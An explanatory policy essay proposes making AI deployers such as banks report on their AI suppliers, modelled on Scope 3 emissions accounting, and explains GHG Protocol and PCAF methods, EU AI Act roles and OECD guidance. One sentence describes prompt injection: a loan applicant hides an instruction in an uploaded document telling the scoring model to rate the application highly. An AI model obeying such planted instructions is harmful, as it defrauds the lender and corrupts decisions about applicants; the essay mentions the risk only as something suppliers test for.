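# Making AI deployers report on their suppliers: disclosure duties modelled on Scope 3 emissions accounting

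## The proposal and the firms in an AI value chain

Scope 3 accounting is the part of corporate greenhouse gas reporting that covers emissions produced by other firms, namely a company's suppliers, its customers and, if it is a lender, its borrowers. A carmaker that buys steel, for example, reports emissions from the steelworks even though it doesn't own or run them. The practice is based on the idea that a buyer has some part in what happens at its suppliers and can find out about it by asking.

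The same idea can apply to artificial intelligence. Most organisations that use AI buy at least some of it, and the companies that make it usually know more about how it fails than the buyers do. A law might be able to make these organisations collect that knowledge from their suppliers and report it, much as companies already collect and report emissions data. The suppliers may then have to ask their own suppliers for information. A duty that passes up a chain of firms in this way is a cascading duty.

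### A bank and its suppliers

A bank might screen loan applicants with software from a vendor. The software sends each applicant's documents, with instructions, to a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task and be used in many products, such as a large language model). Another company made the model, and a cloud firm runs it on its servers. The vendor's software turns the model's answers into a score, and a loan officer acts on the score. These four firms, together with earlier suppliers such as those that gathered and labelled the training data, make up an AI value chain. Upstream is towards the maker of the model, and downstream is towards the bank and its loan applicants.

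Under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, the bank is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives a bank with a credit-scoring system as an example. The vendor is a provider because it develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. It is also a "downstream provider" because it builds a general-purpose model into that system. Credit scoring is one of the uses that make a product a high-risk AI system, the class with the strictest rules, and the vendor must show that its product meets them. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed those rules to December 2027 or later. The model maker is also a provider, but of a model, and has separate duties to document it.

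The cloud firm fits none of these titles neatly. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, calls it an intermediary input supplier. The paper belongs to a series by the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, with support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Schnurr adds that the vendor may have a contract with the cloud firm and none with the company that made the model. Under a reporting duty, a request for safety test results would then go first to a firm that did not run the tests.

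A firm's role can also change. On Schnurr's reading, if the bank dropped the vendor and used a general-purpose assistant to score applicants, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a design, developed with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, for software that ranks job applicants using another company's model. According to the paper, a bank can be the downstream provider while its own personnel department is the deployer.

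The bank in the example, which buys its software, knows who applied, what score each applicant got, how often loan officers overruled the score and, after a few years, who repaid. The vendor gives it instructions for use. Punzi and colleagues describe two sets of documents that the model maker has to prepare. The first is a high-level description for firms that build on the model, such as the vendor. The second is a fuller file, with the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices, and is only for the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The bank is not entitled to either, so it learns about the model only what the vendor passes on.

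So the bank cannot inspect the model, its training data or the tests run on it. It also cannot read the system prompt, the instructions that the vendor's software sends with every application. According to *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias from such prompts, each organisation in a chain sees only the prompts it added itself, though any prompt in the chain can alter the model's behaviour. If the scores begin to disadvantage applicants from one part of the country, the bank can measure the pattern but cannot tell whether the cause is the model, the vendor's prompt or the bank's own data.

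The model maker, by contrast, knows the model but may not know that anyone is using it to judge loan applications. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a lasting asymmetry in which model providers have more technical expertise and resources, while system providers and deployers understand the setting. It adds that some risks arise only once a model is used in a particular product. Whatever its suppliers disclosed, the bank would still have to assess some of the risk itself.

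### What the model maker knows

Safety information here means facts about a model or system that bear on risk: test results, known failures, limits on use, safeguards, incidents and version changes. Developers already publish some of it in model cards. Teichmann summarises the model card as a standard description covering a model's intended uses, an outline of its training data, its performance across subgroups of people and its known ways of failing.

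Version changes are perhaps the most mundane item and, for a bank, among the most useful. Punzi and colleagues list model updates, outages and shifts in output behaviour among the upstream events that can lead to unfair or erroneous scores. A bank might check its screening software carefully in March, and by June the same software might be running on a different model. If nobody tells the bank, it won't know that its March check is now worth little.

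The model maker may also have test results showing that its model reads documents in some languages less reliably than in others. This is a nuisance for a firm that uses the model to draft advertisements, but it could lead a bank with many immigrant customers to turn people down because of the language of their payslips. How much a fact matters depends on the buyer. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an image model used by two businesses. A hospital that uses it to diagnose skin cancer needs to know how accurate it is on darker skin, while a retailer that uses it to check returned goods needs to know how easily a fraudster can fool it.

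An applicant could try to defraud the bank by hiding an instruction in an uploaded document that tells the model to rate the application highly, which engineers call prompt injection. The model maker has probably tested how often such attacks succeed, and it knows which safeguards it has built and which it has left to its customers. It may also have set limits on use, such as requiring human review of credit decisions. Punzi and colleagues want model makers to state clearly whether a model suits high-risk uses and, if so, on what conditions.

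If another lender discovers that the model sometimes invents income figures and tells the model maker, nothing guarantees that the bank will find out. Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to the authorities and not to the public (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Risks Count?*). Public company filings are a poor substitute. The same paper compared AI incidents with the risk disclosures that the companies involved had made to the US securities regulator. Of 1,901 incidents with filings both before and after, half involved a type of risk that the company never disclosed, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of incidents. Those filings are written for investors, so the gap is not evidence that anyone broke the rules. But a bank could not assess a model maker from published filings alone, even where the model maker has to file them.

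The information discussed so far travels downstream. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, adds that deployers also need a way to report problems back up to the supplier who can fix them. The lender with the invented income figures would need this too, because a duty that only required firms to file reports would not get the model repaired.

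### The accountability horizon

In a paper on accountability in algorithmic supply chains, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call the limit the bank faces the accountability horizon, "the point beyond which an actor cannot 'see'". Its position depends on the firm and the chain. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and may know whom those firms deal with. Beyond that, it often cannot find out which firms are involved or what they are doing.

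The vendor is one step from the bank, and the cloud firm is two. The model maker may be two or three steps away, depending on whether the vendor contracts with it directly or through the cloud firm. The model maker in turn relies on data suppliers, labelling firms and sometimes the makers of other models, because developers train models partly on text generated by other models. *Model Maps* (2026), a proposal for documenting these origins, notes that a Californian statute requires developers to disclose whether they used such synthetic data but not exactly where it came from, and that they may claim trade secrecy if asked. The chain can also change from one application to the next, since the software may send a scanned document to one service and a typed one to another. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that empirical records of which organisations supply which are still relatively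 underdeveloped.

A firm cannot identify the firms beyond its horizon, but Cobbe and colleagues stress that it also has incomplete information about the neighbours it does know. These gaps need different remedies, because a list of suppliers would identify the distant firms without helping the bank understand how the model behaves.

They therefore doubt that laws based on risk management suit AI supply chains at all. Assessing the risk of an AI product takes knowledge of both how one firm built it and how another uses it, and in many cases no single firm has enough of both. They argue from the structure of the market and do not measure how much firms actually fail to learn. Part of the argument is also out of date. They were criticising the draft AI Act, under which they feared a downstream customer could be answerable for how a model was made while its maker had no duties. The final Act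 does place duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Their doubt about split knowledge still holds, and it applies fully to a bank that has to report on a model it has never examined.

Cobbe and colleagues do suggest ways to push the horizon back, including tracking data flows between firms and imposing legal duties to disclose who works with whom. A cascading duty to report would be a similar measure. How much it could achieve depends on why knowledge of risks doesn't pass between firms, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial confidentiality; they may not realise they have created a risk; or the risk may come from the way several firms' components interact and appear only when the product is in use. A duty to ask and answer questions directly addresses the first reason. It might help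 with the second, if a question prompts a supplier to run a test. It is close to useless for the third, because no supplier has the answer and somebody has to test the assembled product.

### Where the idea comes from

The three scopes come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a partnership dating from 1998 whose standards now dominate emissions reporting. Deloitte's *Scope 3 Market Instruments and a Temporary Model for Accounting and Reporting* defines Scope 1 as direct emissions from operations that the company owns or controls, which would include the boiler in the bank's head office. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling that the company buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in the value chain, upstream and downstream, in 15 categories. For many companies it is a large part of the total. Columbia Law School's *Scope 3 Emissions in Corporate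 Reporting* (2025) gives the example of fossil fuel companies, whose Scope 3 includes emissions from burning the coal, oil and gas they sell. A bank's Scope 3 includes a share of its borrowers' emissions.

For AI, Scope 1 would cover the risks of systems that the bank builds and runs itself, and Scope 3 the risks in what it buys. Scope 2 has a less obvious equivalent, perhaps cloud computing, which a firm buys by the hour much as it buys electricity. The comparison with lending needs care because the bank collects emissions data from borrowers who want its money, whereas it is only one of a model provider's many customers. Cobbe and colleagues observe that such a customer depends on the provider far more than the provider depends on it.

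Nobody seems to have made this a named proposal. The closest is in *Unmitigated?*, for which Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies and found that 32 of the top 100 acknowledged no AI risks. They offer the three scopes as one model for distinguishing what different firms should report, noting that a developer of general-purpose models and a financial company that uses them in lending are not in comparable positions. Under the scheme they propose, every large company would report on a small common core of risks, plus the risks its sector is vulnerable to and those that come with its role in AI. A large bank that uses AI in lending would report on AI-enabled cyberattacks because it is large, on fraud because it is a bank, and on risks from several AI agents acting together because it deploys AI. But it would not have to ask its AI vendor for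 information, and asking suppliers is most of what makes Scope 3 different from Scopes 1 and 2.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, surveyed company reporting in *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) and found that formal reports often leave out upstream and downstream use and the risks of specific models. Its draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), which are voluntary and still being tested, would have companies cover their entire value chain in both directions and build on existing reporting standards. Scope 3 accounting itself is already being applied to model makers' emissions. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) lists figures that model makers could give their customers, such as the water that a data centre uses per unit of electricity. The list is a shared reference for firms that choose to use it.

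Making deployers report on their suppliers, as in Scope 3, is therefore an analogy assembled from these parts, not a finished bill or standard. Anyone drafting one would have to decide who bears the duty. It could fall on deployers, so that the bank collects and reports the information. This approach has some support in OECD guidance, which extends due diligence on AI to a firm's business relationships as well as its own operations. The duty could instead fall on the model provider, which already has the information. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) says the provider should also disclose which deployers use its model and for what. Or each firm could answer only for what it controls, which is close to the view of BSA (2025), a software trade association that favours a duty of care fitted to a firm's role, expertise and resources.

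## How Scope 3 accounting works and how lenders count borrowers' emissions

Companies that report Scope 3 emissions often know as little about their suppliers as the bank knows about its model maker. Many have never seen a meter reading from a supplier's factory and may not know who supplies their suppliers. They still publish a figure every year, because the rules allow estimates where measurements are missing. Most of the reporting depends on these estimates, so anyone who wants to copy the system for AI needs to know how they work.

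### The 15 categories

The rules come from GHG Protocol's *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard*, published in 2011 after three years of drafting and a trial by 34 companies. An older standard for company-wide reporting required its users to report Scopes 1 and 2 but left Scope 3 optional. Companies that adopt the 2011 standard must report Scope 3 too. Adoption is voluntary unless a government requires it, as some now do.

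Eight of the 15 categories are upstream. They cover purchased goods and services, capital goods (such as machinery), fuel and energy, inbound transport, waste, business travel, commuting and leased assets. The other seven are downstream and include franchises, investments, and the delivery, use and disposal of products. The categories don't overlap, so a company that follows the rules won't count the same tonne twice in its own report.

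A bank's AI software would fall under Category 1, purchased goods and services. Llopis-Garcia, of the firm SOMA AI, argues this in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (2026), which treats inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests, as a service like any other. Category 1 also reaches unusually far up the supply chain. A company must count a purchased product's emissions from the extraction of raw materials to delivery at its own door, whereas for a business flight it need only count emissions from the fuel the airline burns, not from building the aircraft. The count for a purchased product includes emissions from the supplier's suppliers, and from theirs, whether or not the company can name them.

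Some categories require forecasts. A carmaker that sells a million cars this year includes in this year's figure the exhaust emissions expected over the cars' whole lives, perhaps ten years. GHG Protocol describes how the furniture retailer IKEA made a similar forecast for its lamps and appliances. IKEA sorted hundreds of products into 15 groups, estimated each group's power, hours of use and lifetime, and arrived at about 6 million tonnes, a fifth of its total. Nobody had measured any of those emissions, and many hadn't happened yet, but the estimate led IKEA to adopt a target for more efficient products.

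Category 15, investments, covers lenders. An investor reports a share of the emissions of whatever it finances, in proportion to its stake. The 2011 standard made this compulsory for shareholdings, for project finance and for loans with a known purpose, such as building a particular power station. Reporting was optional for general corporate loans, so banks did not have to count much of their ordinary lending.

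### Getting a figure when the supplier sends nothing

Suppose a carmaker buys 1,000 tonnes of steel for €800,000. (The numbers are invented.) If the steelmaker reports 1.5 tonnes of emissions per tonne of steel, the carmaker enters 1,500 tonnes of emissions. If the steelmaker doesn't reply, the carmaker can use an industry average, say 2 tonnes per tonne, and enter 2,000. If its records show only what it paid, it can multiply the spending by an emission factor for the metals industry. At 3 kg per euro, this gives 2,400 tonnes.

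The spending factors come from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Statisticians combine these with each industry's emissions to get average emissions per euro spent. The method requires no data from the supplier, and a company always has some record of what it paid.

The GHG Protocol recommends that a company make rough estimates first, rank the results, and then collect better data on the largest items, rather than question every supplier. Ocean Spray, the American juice producer, chose completeness over precision in its first Scope 3 report and multiplied its spending on ingredients, materials and services by emission factors. By this estimate, purchased goods and services accounted for more than half of its emissions across all three scopes, mostly because of raw materials. Such an estimate is probably accurate enough for deciding which suppliers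 to talk to.

So a supplier's failure to provide data doesn't excuse the buyer from reporting. Under the 2011 standard, a company must account for all its Scope 3 emissions and publicly justify anything it leaves out. A lack of data can count as a justification, and the standard only recommends against leaving out large sources. But a company that knows what it spent and can look up an emission factor will struggle to argue that no estimate was possible. For each category, it must also publish the percentage of emissions it calculated with data from suppliers or other partners, so readers can tell whether a figure relies on suppliers' data or on averages.

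Averages don't reflect what a particular supplier does. *Conceptualization of Artificial Intelligence Use for GHG Scope 3 Emissions Measurement* (2025), a review of the problems in this kind of reporting, lists this among the drawbacks of secondary data, meaning data that doesn't come from the supplier itself. If the steelmaker installs a cleaner furnace, the carmaker's spending-based figure doesn't change. If the price of steel goes up, the figure rises even though the steelmaker emits no more.

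Estimates of the emissions from buying AI depend heavily on the method. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* considers a stylised company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model. Multiplying the spending by an emissions factor gives 13.4 tonnes. An estimate from the volume of text processed gives 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes, and one from figures supplied by the model's provider gives 3.2 to 4.5, though providers mostly don't publish those figures. Llopis-Garcia also finds that the spending method gives higher results, at 1.7 to 12.3 times a physical estimate of the same purchase. That comparison uses a factor of about 0.12 kg per euro, which is an average over software development, consulting and every kind of cloud service, and predates the AI boom. With that factor, a bank that spent €100,000 on AI would get roughly 12 tonnes whichever model it used and wherever the servers were.

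These gaps don't show which method is right, because Llopis-Garcia had no metered energy data to test the physical estimate against. According to the same paper, no major provider publishes the energy its models use per token (a short piece of text, the unit in which providers bill). The EU AI Act requires providers to document energy consumption, but only in the file reserved for the authorities.

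Estimates based on industry averages also affect whether suppliers reply. A supplier that is cleaner than its industry's average looks better once it sends real data. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* makes this argument to model providers, whose actual energy use has tended to be well below outside estimates. But if a supplier is dirtier than average, it looks better by sending nothing, because its customers will then use the average. Averages alone will therefore tend to understate the worst suppliers' emissions, and a buyer has to do something more to get data from them.

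Some buyers require their suppliers to report emissions. Abengoa, a Spanish engineering company that GHG Protocol used as a case study in 2011, required all its suppliers to set up emissions reporting for what it bought from them. It gave them calculation guidance, and templates to send on to their own suppliers. It also wanted the results either verified by a third party or accompanied by the underlying data. Abengoa created this cascading duty by contract, without a law requiring it, and the duty depended on suppliers wanting to keep Abengoa as a customer.

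### How a bank counts its borrowers' emissions

Financed emissions, the part of borrowers' emissions that counts as the lender's, make up over 90% of a financial institution's total emissions, and often more than 99%, according to *Conceptualization of Artificial Intelligence Use for GHG Scope 3 Emissions Measurement*. The usual method for counting them comes from the Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials (PCAF), which Dutch financial institutions founded in 2015 and which had more than 670 members by November 2025. The third edition of PCAF's *Global GHG Accounting and Reporting Standard Part A* (2025) covers ten kinds of asset, including the general-purpose business loans that were optional under the 2011 Scope 3 Standard. GHG Protocol reviewed the first edition and found it conformed to the Scope 3 Standard, but has since closed its review service and hasn't checked the later additions.

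For business loans the calculation is:

financed emissions = the sum, over all loans, of (amount outstanding ÷ borrower's value) × borrower's emissions

The fraction, called the attribution factor, is the lender's share of the borrower. The amount outstanding is what the borrower still owes, so the share falls to zero as the borrower repays. A listed company's value is its enterprise value including cash (EVIC), which is the market value of its shares plus the book value of its debt, plus any minority interests in its subsidiaries. A private company's shares have no market price, so its value is the total equity plus debt on its balance sheet.

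Including cash in enterprise value makes the shares of emissions assigned to shareholders and lenders add up to 100%. Analysts normally subtract a company's cash when they calculate enterprise value. If a company has 50 of equity, 50 of debt and 20 of cash, that method values it at 80. Its shareholders would then account for 50/80 of its emissions and its lenders for another 50/80, or 125% in total. With the cash left in, the value is 100 and each group accounts for 50%.

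Suppose a bank has lent €20m to a listed firm that has an EVIC of €100m and emits 50,000 tonnes a year. The bank's share of those emissions is 20%, or 10,000 tonnes. It has also lent €10m to a private firm that has €40m of equity and debt and emits 8,000 tonnes a year. The bank's share of that firm's emissions is 25%, or 2,000 tonnes. The bank reports 12,000 tonnes of financed emissions in total.

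The two results are not equally trustworthy, and PCAF makes lenders grade them. For business loans the grades are roughly as follows.

| Score | What the lender knows about the borrower's emissions |
|---|---|
| 1 (best) | The borrower's own figure, checked by an outside auditor |
| 2 | The borrower's own figure, unchecked, or an estimate from its energy use |
| 3 | An estimate from what it produces, such as tonnes of steel |
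| 4 | An estimate from its revenue and a factor for its industry |
| 5 (worst) | Only the size of the loan and the borrower's industry |

At score 5, the lender assigns the loan an emissions figure even though it has learned nothing from the borrower except its line of business.

Suppose the listed firm published its emissions without an audit, for a score of 2, and the bank estimated the private firm's emissions from revenue, for a score of 4. The 8,000 tonnes might then be just €32m of revenue multiplied by an industry average of 250 tonnes per million euros. The bank weights the scores by the amounts lent, which gives (20 × 2 + 10 × 4) ÷ 30, or about 2.7.

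A single average of this kind can mislead because it is weighted by euros. A small loan to a very dirty firm barely affects the score, even if the firm accounts for most of the tonnes and the bank has guessed them. Weighted by tonnes, the same two loans would score 2.3. In this case the bank has better data on the bigger emitter, but it could easily be the other way round.

Share prices also affect financed emissions. If the listed firm's EVIC rises from €100m to €125m because its share price goes up, the bank's share drops to 16% and its financed emissions from that loan to 8,000 tonnes, even though neither the loan nor the firm's emissions have changed. PCAF acknowledges this problem. It requires all lenders to report the unadjusted figure, so that results are comparable, and allows them to report an adjusted figure beside it. The third edition also recommends that lenders publish an analysis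 of why their totals changed from one year to the next. That analysis is much more useful than the total for judging whether a bank's borrowers are getting cleaner.

Lenders must also count their borrowers' own Scope 3 emissions, and report them separately. PCAF phased in this requirement by industry, starting with oil, gas and mining, and it has applied to every sector since 2025. These figures are the weakest part of the data because the bank relies on its borrowers' estimates of what their suppliers and customers emit. PCAF concedes that the reliability of such estimates varies greatly by sector and source.

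### How much of it is estimated

A lender usually has the financial data the formula needs, since it knows what it lent and has normally seen the borrower's balance sheet. Emissions data is harder to get. Large listed companies often publish their emissions, and lenders buy the figures in bulk from data vendors such as Bloomberg, MSCI and S&P. Smaller companies often have no figures to publish, because many lack the software and training to track their emissions. For these companies, the bank falls back on estimates with data quality scores of 4 or 5.

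Vendors collect the emissions figures that companies report and fill the gaps with their own models. PCAF advises a lender to use the same vendor for all its shares and bonds, because figures vary between vendors even for Scope 1 and 2, which companies find easiest to measure. A bank that changed vendors could therefore see its financed emissions rise or fall without any change in its loans, and differences between two banks' figures may partly reflect their choice of vendor.

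Estimates of a project's lifetime emissions can vary widely even when its fuel and capacity are known. Citi reported that the one thermal power project it financed in 2009 would emit between 8.7 and 17.4 million tonnes over its life. The whole difference was whether the plant would run for 30 years or 60. The year before, Citi had reported zero because it had financed no fossil-fuel plants. GHG Protocol presented Citi's example as a model of good reporting, and in one respect it was, because Citi gave both ends of the range and the assumption behind them.

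*Conceptualization of Artificial Intelligence Use for GHG Scope 3 Emissions Measurement* cites research finding that most Scope 3 reporting has no independent assurance, and that the share of companies disclosing any Scope 3 emissions rose only from 50% in 2010 to 56% in 2021. Voluntary reporting grew this little even though a detailed and widely respected standard had existed for ten years.

### Why the same tonne appears in several reports

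A power station burns gas to power an office fridge. The emissions are Scope 1 for the power company, Scope 2 for the office's owner, and Scope 3 for both the firm that made the fridge and the shop that sold it. Under the rules, all four companies can report the same tonne.

GHG Protocol intends this overlap because each of the four can help reduce the tonne in a different way. The power company can switch to cleaner sources, the owner can use the fridge more sparingly, the manufacturer can make it more efficient, and the shop can stock better models. If only one of them had to count the tonne, the other three would have less reason to act. The scopes do prevent two companies from counting the same emission under Scope 1, but Scope 3 figures overlap, so GHG Protocol warns against adding them up across companies to get the total for a region.

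In finance, some of the overlap disappears because funders divide a company's emissions among themselves. If three banks and a group of shareholders fund one company, their shares add up to 100%, so its emissions are counted once. But if a bank lends to a power company and also to a factory that buys the power, the same emissions enter its total twice, first directly and then through the factory's Scope 2. PCAF regards this as unavoidable and asks lenders to show Scopes 1 and 2 separately from Scope 3, so that readers can see where the overlap may be. When two banks lend to each other, each one's emissions include a share of the other's, which include a share of its own, and so on. PCAF allows them to break this loop by ignoring the loan in the other direction.

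Critics object that Scope 3 puts the same tonne in many firms' accounts, so no single firm is responsible for it. The accounting scholars Robert Kaplan and Karthik Ramanna have proposed an alternative called e-liability. Each firm would add its direct emissions to those it took on with its purchases, and pass the total to its customers along with the goods. Each tonne would then be on only one firm's books at a time. The scheme requires every supplier in the chain to keep such books. It also leaves out most emissions that occur after a sale, so a carmaker would no longer account for its cars' exhaust. Defenders of Scope 3 can fairly reply that exhaust is the largest source of emissions a carmaker can influence.

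Whether double counting does harm depends on what people use the figures for. A company can still use them to find its biggest sources of emissions, even if other companies count the same emissions. Double counting does harm when somebody adds the reports together, or when several firms each take credit for the same cut. GHG Protocol says that its Scope 3 figures aren't designed for comparing one company with another, because differences in method and company size can explain the gap. PCAF, however, presents comparability between lenders as one of its main benefits, but its common formula doesn't quite make lenders' figures comparable while the inputs vary so much.

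If an AI version of Scope 3 required every bank that used a model to report on it, the same test results would appear in hundreds of filings. By the GHG Protocol's reasoning, this repetition is acceptable as long as each bank can do something about what it reports.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Governments have begun to make Scope 3 reporting compulsory, and most of them have softened the duty while doing so.

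IFRS S2, from the International Sustainability Standards Board, is the nearest thing to a world standard. It requires companies to disclose Scopes 1, 2 and 3, but is binding only in countries that adopt it. Companies may skip Scope 3 in their first year of reporting. After that they need only use information available without undue cost or effort, so in practice they can use estimates. In December 2025 the board added reliefs aimed largely at banks and insurers. Financial institutions may now limit their Category 15 figure to loans and investments, leaving out derivatives and the emissions of companies whose share or bond sales they arranged and of customers they insure. The amendments take effect for financial years starting in 2027, but companies can apply them earlier. PwC's *PCAF releases updated guidance for measurement of financed emissions* (2025) says the third edition of PCAF's guidance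 supports the coverage expected under IFRS S2, the EU standards and Californian law, so a bank can use much the same calculations for all of them.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive would originally have reached companies with as few as 250 employees. The Omnibus I Directive of 2026 raised the threshold to more than 1,000 employees and more than €450m in turnover, and limited what those companies may ask of smaller suppliers. Llopis-Garcia explains that companies still in scope must disclose Scope 3 emissions for every significant category if climate change is material to them. Revised reporting standards, which apply from 2027, keep that requirement and add a separate line within Category 1 for emissions from purchased cloud computing and data-centre services, where applicable. The EU has therefore already written one narrow duty for AI buyers to report on their suppliers,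 although it covers carbon and not safety.

California's SB 253, passed in 2023, applies to US companies with annual revenue above $1bn that do business in the state. It phases in reporting of Scopes 1 and 2 from 2026 and Scope 3 from 2027. Its penalty rules are especially relevant to anyone drafting a similar law for AI. A company faces no penalty for a misstatement in its Scope 3 figures if it had a reasonable basis for them and disclosed them in good faith. Until 2030 the state can penalise it over Scope 3 only for failing to file. The law requires companies to publish their best estimates about other firms, and without this protection a cautious legal department would have every reason to say as little as possible.

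GHG Protocol is revising the 2011 standard with the International Organization for Standardization. Its working groups have discussed proposals that include a firm limit on how much of its Scope 3 emissions a company may leave out, and separate totals for emissions calculated from specific data and from averages. Separate totals would bring ordinary companies closer to what lenders already do with their scores, and would make it much harder to mistake a report based mostly on averages for one based on specific data.

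## The case for making deployers collect and report

Scope 3 rules make buyers collect and report emissions data that their suppliers are better placed to measure. A similar duty on AI deployers would require a bank, for example, to find out what it can about the model behind its loan software and publish the result. Those who come closest to supporting such a law have each defended part of it, usually while recommending something milder, and the parts fit together fairly well.

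### Why start with the deployer

A general-purpose model affects loan applicants only when someone uses it to assess them, and its developer may not know that anyone does. *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025), by the non-profit consultancy BSR, adds that safeguards strict enough for every use would impair some harmless ones. Deployers are "closest to the use of genAI systems", so they are better placed to notice the risks of a particular use and the faults that appear after launch. The argument is sound, even though BSR's members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which have an obvious interest in who ends up with the responsibility.

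The deployer also deals with the person affected. A rejected applicant complains to the bank, and the bank's supervisor writes to the bank. In *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the technology executive Kostakis Bouzoukas writes that when a main feature runs on another company's model, "part of the product's behavior and customer experience is effectively outsourced". The company is still responsible for its promises to its customers. BSR says that when remedying a harm needs work from several firms, one of them should be the single point of contact, because otherwise each will blame the others. BSR doesn't insist that this be the deployer, but the bank is probably the only firm in the chain that the applicant has heard of.

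A national authority can also usually enforce a reporting duty on the deployer. The bank has a licence, offices and a supervisor in the country where it lends, while the model maker may have none of these. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) describe a similar gap in the United States in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies with publicly traded shares to file detailed reports. OpenAI and Anthropic were private when the paper appeared, so they had no such duty, but listed companies that relied on their models did. Strauss and colleagues want to change the rules so that very large private companies must report as well. Until then, requiring listed customers to report on their AI suppliers would reveal some of the same information.

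This argument is weaker in the EU, where the AI Act applies to foreign model makers that sell there, and it would weaken in the United States if the model makers listed their shares. It is strongest for a small country, which is unlikely to be able to make a foreign model maker report but can tell its own banks what to file.

Large deployers also have purchasing power. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue that big buyers can "shape the trajectory of AI development" by what they agree to buy. Their main example is the US military, which has a budget of $916 billion a year and purchasing rules that affect contractors' products from design to delivery, including those of foreign suppliers. Walmart and Apple similarly set labour and environmental standards for their suppliers. Buyers of AI could require suppliers to meet set risk benchmarks before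 bidding.

All of these examples come from other industries, and each has one enormous customer that can buy elsewhere. A bank, by contrast, is one of many thousands of customers for a popular model. The paper's better evidence is that some sellers of AI services have promised to cover their customers' legal losses without limit. Moreira Tomei and colleagues attribute this to the need to keep sales up while customers are nervous about the risks. So suppliers seem to respond when enough customers worry about the same thing.

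One reason to legally require customers to ask their AI suppliers for information is that companies left to themselves mostly report good news. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 filings about AI that US companies made between November 2022 and September 2025 to announce significant events. A language model classified about two-thirds of them as positive in tone. Safety and safeguards rarely came up.

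A bank asking alone also bears the whole burden of asking and is easy to ignore. Banks could ask together, and the OECD encourages companies to pool their influence, but only within competition law, which makes competitors wary of agreeing on what to demand from a supplier. If the law fixed the questions, the banks wouldn't have to agree on them. No bank would be at a disadvantage for asking questions its supplier would rather not answer, and the model maker could write its answers once and send them to everybody. This is probably the best reason for compulsion, and it goes beyond what any of these writers propose.

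### How far its supporters go

The most detailed support comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The OECD released the guidance at the India AI Impact Summit, according to AusNCP, Australia's contact point for the OECD's business guidelines (*OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, 2026). The guidance covers firms that supply inputs such as data, money and computing power, firms that develop or run AI systems, and firms that use them, including financial institutions. It treats firms that use AI systems as roughly equivalent to the AI Act's deployers.

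The OECD wants a user such as the bank to survey all its uses of AI, decide which ones deserve a closer look and identify the firms behind them. If one of those firms looks high-risk, the bank should go to it directly and ask for:

- the responsible-AI standards it has committed to
- the serious risks it has found
- how it decides which of them to deal with first
- what it has done or plans to do about them
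- how it tracks the results
- whether it helps to put harm right.

If the bank gets no answers, or answers with too little detail, it can use shared industry assessments, academic studies, safety ratings and reports by campaign groups, but it should keep asking.

That covers a large part of what a cascading duty would, without requests passing from supplier to supplier. Most of the six items concern how the supplier manages risk, so a supplier could answer nearly all of them well without disclosing how often its model misreads a payslip. The OECD also suggests concentrating on "control points", the few firms that a great many others depend on, rather than sending questions all the way up the chain. Makers of large general-purpose models may qualify. If the bank can establish that the model maker does its own due diligence, that gives it some reassurance, and it need not investigate every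 firm further up.

According to the OECD, a buyer whose supplier won't cooperate can write its expectations into contracts, offer longer contracts for better conduct, take the matter to regulators or warn that it may leave. The OECD acknowledges that leaving may be impossible when there are only a few developers to choose from. In that case, it recommends that the buyer record the problem internally and keep monitoring it, and suggests that the buyer may want to explain publicly why it is staying.

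All three groups should also publish the significant risks they have found and what they are doing about them, with due regard for commercial secrets. Since those risks include ones that come from suppliers, a bank that followed the advice would publish something about its suppliers' AI. It would not have to list its suppliers or say which ones had answered its questions. The OECD also warns that "one enterprise's responsibility should not be shifted to others". On that principle, the bank's questions could not replace the model maker's own duties.

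The OECD's due diligence guidance for responsible AI is voluntary, but anyone can complain about a company to a government's national contact point, which offers mediation and then issues a statement. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the civil society network OECD Watch calls the guidance useful but is disappointed that it doesn't identify AI's risks to people and the environment. This omission makes the guidance less useful to a bank deciding what to ask its AI vendor.

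Partnership on AI comes closer to asking for a public report on suppliers. Its draft recommendations, published in July 2026, prompt a company to explain where AI risks concentrate in its value chain, such as in its dependence on model providers. The company should also say which risks it can reduce itself and which need action by vendors or others. Another question in the draft is, "What leverage is used to address risks held by other entities?" A bank that answered these questions properly would be reporting on its suppliers' AI.

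But the draft covers only material information, whose omission could reasonably be expected to influence the report's main readers. A bank could decide that its dependence on one model maker was not material and leave it out. Partnership on AI also stresses that it is not creating a new reporting requirement, and the draft has no procedure for getting the facts from vendors.

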